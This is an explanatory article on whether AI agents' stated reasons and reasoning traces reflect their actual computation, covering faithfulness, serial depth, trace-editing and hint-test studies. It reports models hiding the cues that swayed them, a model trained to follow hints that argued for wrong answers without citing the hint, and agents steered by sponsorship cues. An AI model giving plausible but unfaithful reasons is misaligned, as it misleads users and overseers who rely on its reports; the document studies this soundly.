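# How AI agents explain their decisions: stated reasons, actual computation and the cost of model complexity

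## What an explanation of an agent's decision is

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, editing files or buying things. An explanation of an agent's decision is an account, usually in words, of why it took one action rather than another. Most agents today run on large language models, which calculate each action using billions of numbers that nobody reads directly. The explanation is ordinary text and may not match the calculation.

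In a hypothetical case, a user asks a travel agent program for a Friday flight from New York to Los Angeles. The search page lists six flights. The cheapest costs $190 and connects in Denver. The program books a nonstop flight for $260, which is listed first on the page. When the user asks why it passed over the cheapest flight, the program answers that the Denver connection leaves only 50 minutes and that the user would lose a day if they missed it. This answer is sensible, but it may have little to do with the computation that led the program to choose the nonstop flight.

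### From text to a booking

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. The software splits the user's request and the search page into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer uses weights set during training to recombine the numbers, drawing on earlier tokens in the text. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. It then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation to get the next token.

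Many models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical model writes that the squares of the legs add up to 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. The trace can help produce the answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for computing the next one. Here, the model can use the 13 it wrote when it adds up the sides. But computing each token also involves a great deal of calculation that doesn't appear in the text, so only experiments can show how much of the answer came from the written steps.

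A model becomes an agent when software turns some of its text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. For *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a typical shopping agent. At each step, the model receives the visible part of a web page, writes thoughts and a short memory note, and issues one of nine commands, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a form. The software carries out the command and returns the new page. The loop ends when a product is in the cart or after ten actions.

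In the flight case, the decision happens when the model writes a click command. If the software takes the most probable token, the model booked the $260 flight because the token for that flight scored higher than the token for the $190 flight. Anything that widened the gap between those scores helped cause the booking, which might include the short connection, the order of the list, or a phrase in the operator's instructions. When the user later asks why, the model generates its answer by the same procedure, from a text that now includes a record of the booking. That procedure doesn't ensure that the answer reports what moved the scores.

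### What "why?" can ask for

The user may only want to know whether the nonstop flight was a good choice. An answer to that question is a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of how philosophers and psychologists understand explanation, distinguishes justifications from accounts of the actual decision process. The Denver answer justifies the booking if the user cares about missed connections, regardless of how the program made its decision.

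Agents sometimes make a decision before learning what the user wants. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 committed to a $280 Southwest flight as "the cheapest plausible option" before the traveller had stated any preference. The right flight was on American Airlines, with one layover and lounge access. The stated reason may well accurately report what drove the choice, but it does not justify the choice, because the model did not yet have the traveller's preferences. GPT-5.5 committed to a flight this early in 19 of 67 opening replies, and 11 of the 19 choices were wrong.

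A different user may want to know what caused the agent to book that flight. The flight's position on the page may well be one cause. Cherep and colleagues had agents built on 17 models choose between pairs of products while they varied price, rating, viewing order and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" Among people choosing between the same pairs, viewing order shifted choices by about 4 percentage points and the added lines by about 10. Among the agents, these factors shifted choices by as much as 90 points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that telling a shopping agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. Being at the top of the list doesn't justify booking a flight, so a user who asks only for good reasons won't be told about the flight's position, even if it caused the booking.

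Someone who asks why an agent made a decision may also want to know what would have changed it. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that points to the changes in the input that would have led to another outcome. "With a 90-minute connection I would have booked the $190 flight" is one example, and anyone who can rerun the agent can check it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) effectively ran such a check on sponsored flights. When the operator's instructions contained a mild sponsorship cue, ten open-weight models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are old, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. Still, "you would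 probably not have got the sponsored flight if you had asked for a table first" is true of the models tested and useful to know, and it can be established without examining their activations.

Whichever of these the user has in mind, the question is almost always a comparison. Miller's survey found that people mostly ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative the foil. "Because a nonstop flight avoids the risk of a missed connection" explains why the program did not pick the Denver flight, but not why it did not pick the later nonstop flight. Users often leave the foil unstated, so the program has to guess it.

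Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, with the listener in mind. On this view, a full list of everything that moved the two scores would only be raw material for an explanation. The evidence comes mostly from people explaining things to other people, and Miller infers that they will want the same from machines, which seems likely. But a selective explanation can look reasonable and still go wrong, for example by mentioning the Denver connection and leaving out the order of the list.

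### Faithful, plausible, legible, predictive

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the most important distinction among the standards researchers use to judge explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The paper's worst case is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the program's reasoning. Miller, however, allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win trust. That may be harmless when only a plane ticket is at stake, but it is hard to defend in court.

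Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

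Legibility, a more modest property, is how easily a person can read and follow the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 for gibberish to 4 for a trace that is easy to follow and in the user's language. A trace can score 4 even if its reasoning is confused or irrelevant to the final answer. The five models they tested all averaged above 97% of the maximum, which shows that their traces are easy to read but not that they are faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list readability and faithfulness as separate conditions for learning anything from a trace, and note that the newest models depend less on writing out their reasoning.

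The remaining standard is simulatability, which is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict what the system will do in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite.

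Suppose the order of the list did decide which flight the program booked. The answer about Denver is then legible and plausible but unfaithful. It will also lead the user to wrongly expect the program to take a cheap nonstop flight next time even if that flight is third on the page. A printout of every activation would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could read it or use it to predict anything. "I took the first flight on the list" would be faithful and legible and would predict the next booking very well, but many users would find it hard to believe. If the website listed nonstop flights first, the false answer about Denver would also predict the program's choices quite well, until the website changed its sorting.

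Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a human as the predictor. But a good prediction can also come from a false story that fits the cases tested, or from information in the explanation that is not about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had an AI judge predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step trace for the first question raised the judge's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while an explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. They then gave the judge one model's trace and had it predict the other models' answers. The trace from Meta's Llama 3 still raised accuracy by 18 points, compared with 24 when the judge predicted Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information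 about the passage, and a smaller part from information about Llama.

The advantage of traces is not consistent either. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that, on yes/no questions, explanations helped both people and AI judges predict a model's answers, but traces helped the judges no more than explanations written afterwards. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how well it let people predict the model.

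### Transparent models

These four standards apply to explanations, but people also call models themselves transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes at least three meanings of the word. In the strictest sense, a person could work through the model's whole calculation by hand. The travel program would qualify if it were just a short list of rules: drop connections under 60 minutes, drop fares over $300, take the cheapest flight left. Lipton calls this "simulatability", which is confusing because it concerns the whole model and not what a reader can predict from an explanation. Each rule would also make sense on its own, which Lipton calls decomposability. A list of 5,000 rules could still be decomposable but too long to work through by hand. Lipton's third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. For some simple models, mathematicians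 can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

A large language model is not transparent in any of these senses. Lipton points out that people are not either. When a human travel agent says why they chose a flight, they are explaining the choice after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the choice. After-the-fact explanations are very useful in practice because they work with any model, however complex. But Lipton warns that developers who tune them to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce misleading explanations that sound plausible.

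### Who is asking

Different people need explanations for different purposes. A user whose agent has booked a trip wants to know whether the booking fits their wishes. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) found that human travel agents routinely answer this by linking each choice to something the client asked for. One travel agent described replacing a hotel's stock photo of a meeting room with a picture of the spa for clients who cared about the spa. A short, selective answer is right for this purpose, ideally with room for a follow-up question.

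Now suppose that the user is an office manager and the traveller is a colleague, who would have preferred to save the $70. The colleague did not choose the program and may want the decision changed. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful to someone in this position only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false and offers a way to challenge them. "The connection leaves 50 minutes" passes the first test, since the colleague can look it up. "We selected the best option for your needs" does not. (What the law requires an explanation to contain is a further question.)

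The developer needs the actual causes of a decision, including any that make the agent look bad. If the order of the list decided the booking but the agent's explanation is about Denver, the developer will examine how the program handles connections, which was not the problem. Barez and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The car's written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead, so engineers who believe it will try to fix the wrong fault.

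An auditor usually cares more about the pattern across bookings than about any single one. *TourMart* (2026), a proposal for auditing travel assistants, opens with a compliance officer whose audit committee asks whether the company's assistant steers travellers towards bookings that earn it higher commission. The committee can't answer this from explanations of individual bookings, however many it collects, because each explanation might be reasonable even if the bookings as a whole favour higher commissions.

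What would answer it looks more like the work of Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, who gave 28 language models 3,600 hotel choices, each presented twice with the order of the options swapped. For the choices between two hotels, Kireyev fitted this formula to each model's bookings:

P(choose A) = σ( *c* + *f*(price of A) − *f*(price of B) + **γ** · (other features of A − other features of B) )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, *f* describes how the model responds to price, and **γ** holds the weights the model gives to features such as review scores. The constant *c* measures any tendency to choose the hotel listed first, and swapping the order separates that tendency from a real preference. Five small models chose the first option 88 to 100% of the time. Most of the rest responded to both price and quality but weighted them very differently. On the same tasks,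 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393.

Each of these results explains how a model chooses hotels, and an auditor could act on it, but it would be of little use to the traveller who wants to know about Denver. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) concludes that no single form of explanation is enough for every task, and the flight case suggests that length is not the main obstacle. The user wants one or two reasons, which would be hard to find in a text that included everything the developer and the auditor need. Selecting only what suits the user would leave out the causes that the other two are looking for.

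## Whether the written steps produce the answer

The travel program gave its reason about Denver after it had booked the flight. A model writes a reasoning trace before it gives its answer, so the trace can help produce the answer. Whether it does depends on how much the model could have worked out without writing, and on whether the later computation uses the trace's content.

### What writing adds

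A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes every token through the same stack of layers. Many calculations can run at once within a layer, but each layer has to wait for the one below it, which limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence for a single token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information inside the network travels only upwards through the layers and forwards to later tokens. A result near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters at the first layer on the next pass.

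Take a toy model that can do only two arithmetic operations in a row for each token, and count every number as one token. If someone asks it for ((7 × 6 − 5) × 3 + 9) ÷ 4 and allows no working, it gets to 42, then 37, and has to answer with three operations still to do. All it can do is guess. With room to write, it can produce:

1. 7 × 6 − 5 = 37
2. 37 × 3 + 9 = 120
3. 120 ÷ 4 = 30

The model does two operations and writes 37. It then reads 37 back from the text, does two more operations and writes 120, which leaves one division. The text passes intermediate results to later steps, but it omits 42 and 111 because the model computed and used each of them within a single pass.

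The limit applies to steps that must happen in sequence, and a large task may need few of them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a model adds eight two-digit numbers in pairs, writing the sums 181, 140, 79 and 92 and then the total, 492. A network can add all the pairs at the same time, so eight numbers take three rounds of addition and a thousand take only ten.

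Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the limit into a number. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest chain of elementary operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that can run between one readable token and the next. Adding up *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* operations, because of the trick with pairs. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models they calculate a maximum of

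11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Making the text a thousand times longer adds only about 200 operations to the chain. But every token the model writes opens a new chain that can start from earlier results, so a trace of 1,000 tokens allows chains up to roughly 1,000 times as long.

The formula gives an upper limit on what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far less. It also counts single multiplications, so it can't tell us whether a particular task needs a trace. It is still a good reason to expect the need for a trace to vary with the task. Comparing six flights on price and connection time takes few sequential steps, since the model can process all six at once, so the travel program could probably choose without writing anything. Planning a ten-leg trip, where each booking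 restricts the next, is more likely to need a trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems can't be solved by any low-depth circuit.

### Working memory and what its words mean

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use its trace as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The architecture supports only the first claim. They base the second on training, because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so tend to use words as people do. They concede that a model could in principle give its tokens different meanings, and that heavy training which rewards only correct answers may make traces less readable. On easier tasks, they say, a model may write out its reasoning merely because it tends to, in which case nothing in the architecture makes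 the answer depend on the text.

The depth measure has the same gap, because whoever calculates it has to decide which intermediate outputs count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a looser rule that would accept any intermediate output with only a small number of bits. Under that rule, a model that reasoned in invented symbols would score as well as one that reasoned in English.

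Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, accept that the tokens carry the computation forward but deny that this makes them an explanation. They describe someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add one word in each interval. That person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the mental work between words, so a stranger could easily misunderstand the board.

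Their numerical example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each value depends on all the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth value, 42, first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs all five numbers, but the list does not reveal the rule that produced 42. A different program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and be just as accurate. This proves that a useful trace need not mean what it appears to mean. Experiments are needed to find out whether models trained on English use such codes.

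*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, draws on experiments reported in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with the correct path and a log of the steps a standard search algorithm took to find it. It solved 79.9% of new mazes, while a model trained without the logs solved 10.0%. Another model, trained with the logs swapped between mazes so that each described the wrong maze, solved 83.3%.

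Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding only correct paths. In one model that had learned from correct logs, accuracy on the type of maze it was trained on rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model, that share barely changed.

The swapping result does not carry over to long chains of arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up partly by the same group, used word problems in which each quantity depends on earlier ones and a program can check every step of the working. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. For some models, the researchers randomly shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of the training traces.

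| Traces used in training | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None, answer only | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so by 20 operations the irrelevant traces were almost no help. The serial-depth argument predicts this, since a long chain needs the right intermediate results and another problem's trace does not contain them. The results with scrambled traces support Levy and colleagues. The scrambled text still contained the names and numbers, and the model could evidently use them, but no person could have followed it. It is less clear why irrelevant logs help with mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters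 more than correct content.

Puduppully and colleagues also checked the steps written by the model trained only on correct traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no error in form or arithmetic but used a quantity that the problem did not call for. Some of these errors are harmless, such as when a step uses the wrong one of two quantities that both equal 21. The experiment did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace may accurately record a muddled calculation. But the results do show that a correct answer with tidy steps is weaker evidence of a sound derivation when the problem is harder than those in training.

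All these models learned a single artificial task from scratch, so they could not have learned the ordinary use of words on which Korbak and colleagues rely. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar maze results after retraining an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from ordinary text. Even so, deliberately training a model on wrong traces shows only what traces can be like, and commercial models may be different.

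### Editing the trace

To test a finished model, researchers can change its trace and ask for the answer again. Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, established this method in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences. The researchers cut them off after each sentence, inserted mistakes, reworded them, or replaced them with rows of dots.

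Cutting off the trace showed that having it changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of grade-school science questions and one similar set, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Inserting mistakes into the trace gave much the same ranking. The model was clearly using the text in one algebra problem, where 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the working, the model continued from there to 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

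The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation that comes with a longer text was not enough by itself to do so. Rewording the trace barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against the kind of private code in word choice that Levy and colleagues describe, at least in that model. A later version of the dots test, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This effectively tests the result of deleting the trace, because one token adds almost no computation.

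Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight question sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without a trace. A model can also rely on a trace without benefiting much from it. On a set of logic questions, the larger model relied on its trace more than on any other set except algebra, but the trace raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

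*Unreliable narrators* (2026), a general-audience account of these tests by the Canadian AI institute Amii, argues that if an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the specific words were not crucial. This is true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show that the trace did nothing. The toy model can still reach the answer without any one of its three lines of working, but it would be guessing without all three. Deleting the first line leaves 37 in the second, deleting the second leaves 120 in the third, and deleting the third leaves only one easy division to do.

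### Deleting one step at a time

In the largest recent test of whether written steps produce the answer, Basu and Chakraborty (2026, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*) asked 16 models to think step by step, split each response into sentences, and asked for the answer again with one sentence missing. On 486 medical questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6-R wrote about six steps per question and got 93.4% right. The researchers call reasoning like this decorative, because deleting any one step changed the model's answer only 1.7% of the time, and the model gave its original answer 88.9% of the time when it was given the question with just one of the steps.

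Repetition in the trace could also explain these figures. In the example that opens the paper, the last of 11 steps names the diagnosis and gives the answer as B. Basu and Chakraborty describe no procedure for removing such lines, so when they delete step 3, the model can still copy its answer from step 11. Lanham and colleagues foresaw a similar problem and avoided rewording whole traces because the model almost always stated its answer near the end. The question also stays in the prompt, and a strong model may be able to answer it without any steps. In that case the trace was unnecessary, but deleting single sentences can't distinguish this case from the others.

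Basu and Chakraborty also found that writing out steps raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on grade-school maths by 55 percentage points, yet deleting any one step changed only 3.6% of its answers. They conclude that the model benefits from the structure of the written steps rather than their content. But maths working usually repeats each result in the next line, as the toy model's does, so deleting one step would change few answers even if the content were essential.

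They do consider the objection that a model might have several routes to its answer. If there are *k* routes, they argue, deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on film reviews after only 0.1% of deletions, which they say would imply an absurd number of routes, at least 1,000. But the argument fails with just two routes, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact and the answer never changes. Their formula also makes 1,000 the largest possible number of routes, not the smallest.

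High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its verdict on film reviews after 88.3% of deletions, and the paper presents it as the clearest case of genuine reasoning. But when it saw the review with only one step, it matched its original verdict just 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time. Perhaps the software failed to read many of the replies, which would also have counted as changed answers in the deletion test. The study had already had an error of this type, and Claude's rate on a news-sorting task fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted answers. Two DeepSeek-R1 models changed their maths answers after more than 90% of deletions, without a warning sign like o4-mini's low match rate.

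### Which steps look important

Another way to measure a step's effect is to compare the model's chance of reaching its final answer just before and just after the step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped traces at both points, had the model finish 50 times from each, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original trace. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that both read like routine self-checks. The first said that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this did not change the chance. The later one said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%, because those coordinates did contain a wrong sign.

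Steps with a large effect were rare. In the smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters and its extended reasoning mode switched off, about 1.8% of steps moved the odds by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. Without extra training, the best of these judges scored about a ninth of what a perfect judge could have scored given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that ceiling on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20% on traces that ended in a correct one. The study did not test human readers, but a reader of a correct solution should probably not trust their impression of which step was decisive.

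A step may be essential even if it has no effect on the odds, because the model writes a new continuation after each cut and can write the missing step again. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working through a logical expression that it reliably solves. The model needs the value of each part, but stopping it before any of those steps makes no difference, because it then computes that part anyway. All three lines of the toy model's working would score zero for the same reason.

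A broader finding in the paper needs the same caution. The share of responses with good odds of a correct answer from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% when the extended reasoning mode was on. Du and colleagues describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". However, the continuations used to estimate those odds contained full reasoning traces of their own. The result shows that the model would reliably reach the correct answer by writing out its reasoning, but leaves open whether it could have done so without writing.

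### When the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict the model's final answer, and ran it at every point in the trace. At the same points, they cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately. They also had a separate language model read the text up to each point and report which answer, if any, the text had reached.

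On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's probability for the answer did not change.

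On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three predictions started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared the two sets by measuring the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed over a trace, where zero means they rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. Real changes of answer also occurred on the easier recall questions. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language. At step 38 the text mentioned the difference between versions, and the probe's prediction switched at around the same time.

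A probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model might still need the rest of the trace to confirm or correct it. Stopping early is a better test because it removes everything that would have followed. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports the results of stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's prediction as the answer. On the recall questions, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, it saved only 33%, with no loss of accuracy. So most of the text on the recall questions came too late to make much difference. Goodfire calls such text performative but says it doesn't mean to imply deception. Training rewards correct answers even when the trace is longer than necessary.

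Phrases such as "wait" and "aha", which signal a change of course, were somewhat informative. They appeared about half as often per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout as in other traces. Their timing was less useful. They tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in some cases and come before it in others, depending on the model, the questions and how the researchers set their thresholds.

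These results fit the serial-depth argument, since recalling a fact takes few sequential steps and solving a hard science problem takes many. An agent picking one of six flights is probably closer to recall, although Boppana and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. The text may also lag behind the computation on hard questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions, where DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero.

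## Whether the written reasons mention what swayed the answer

A trace can help a model reach its answer and still leave out something that influenced it. If the order of the list swayed the travel program, its trace might compare prices and connections without mentioning the order. A reader couldn't tell, because the trace is their only evidence of what moved the scores. Researchers get around this by planting an influence themselves and checking whether the trace mentions it. Many people already rely on traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

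### The hint test

The usual experiment is the hint test, which plants a clue in a question and checks whether a model that followed the clue says so. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 498 multiple-choice exam questions as follows:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
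3. Keep the case only if the answer moved to D. If it stayed at B or moved to A or C, drop it.
4. Check whether the trace credits the hint.

The score is the share of kept cases where the trace includes the hint as a reason for the answer. Young's other hints included a claim that the model had picked D in an earlier conversation, fake metadata containing an answer key, a note giving the letter the automatic grader expected, and a statement that someone had obtained the answer key without permission.

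A hint test catches only one kind of failure. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. If the order of the list alone decided the flight booking, the program's explanation about Denver was incomplete because it omitted the order, and unsound because it cited the short connection. A hint test could show that the list order was missing, but not that the short connection was irrelevant.

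### Correcting for chance

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have moved to the hinted option without any hint. The Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a normalised score:

score = min( *s* / α, 1 ), where α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) · *p*)

Here *s* is the share of kept cases in which the model credits the hint in its trace, and *n* is the number of options. Among questions where the model's first answer was not the hinted option, *p* is the share in which the answer moved to the hinted option and *q* is the share in which it moved to some other option. The correction assumes that chance moves are spread evenly over all the options the model did not pick first. There are *n* − 2 such options besides the hinted one, so *q* / (*n* − 2) of the answers should move to the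 hinted option by chance. α is the fraction of moves to the hinted option that remains after subtracting these.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to one of the other two, so *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.04. Chance should account for 20 of the 200 moves, which makes α 0.9. If 45 of the 200 traces attribute the answer to the hint, *s* is 22.5% and the normalised score is 25%, which equals 45 divided by the 180 moves that chance does not explain.

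The assumption that chance moves land evenly across the options works poorly when the hint is correct. A correct hint can only move an answer that was wrong at first, and a model that tries such a question again may well find the right answer by itself. If 40 of 60 chance moves go to the correct, hinted option, the formula bases its estimate on the other 20 and subtracts 10 moves instead of 40. It then counts the remaining 30 as cases where the hint worked, although those traces had no influence to report, so the score comes out too low.

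### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers were always in the same position, and found that models followed these features without mentioning them. They also tested the influence of social stereotypes, using questions about two people that can't be answered from the text. One example is which of two women on a conference panel knew her material, when one uses a wheelchair and the other has blonde hair.

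Luo and colleagues reproduce a clear example from later work. GPT-3.5 had to choose the better nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities, and it favoured the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it favoured the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Most of its explanations cited skills or age, and none cited gender.

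Anthropic then tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including one that claimed unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. On average, the models mentioned the hints they used less often when the questions were harder. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

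The researchers suspected that the models left out the hints because they hardly needed their traces for these questions. If so, training a model to make better use of its trace might help. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. Its scores for mentioning the hints at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of exam questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

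In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its traces. It often argued at length that the wrong answer was right. This is not very surprising, since rewarding only the answer gives the model no incentive to report where the answer came from, but it shows that the reasons in a trace can be very different from the cause of the decision.

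### Different models, different judges

The figures of 25% and 39% describe two models from early 2025. Young tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, using only wrong hints. The models followed the hints in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, classified 69.7% of the reasoning traces in those cases as crediting the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

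Young also scored the traces in a second way. A program searched each trace for keywords such as "professor" or "string match" and counted any match as an acknowledgment of the hint. Three language models voted on the traces that had no match. This method gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed most about hints that apply social pressure.

| Type of hint | Credited, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Credited, according to word search and vote |
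|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata with an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

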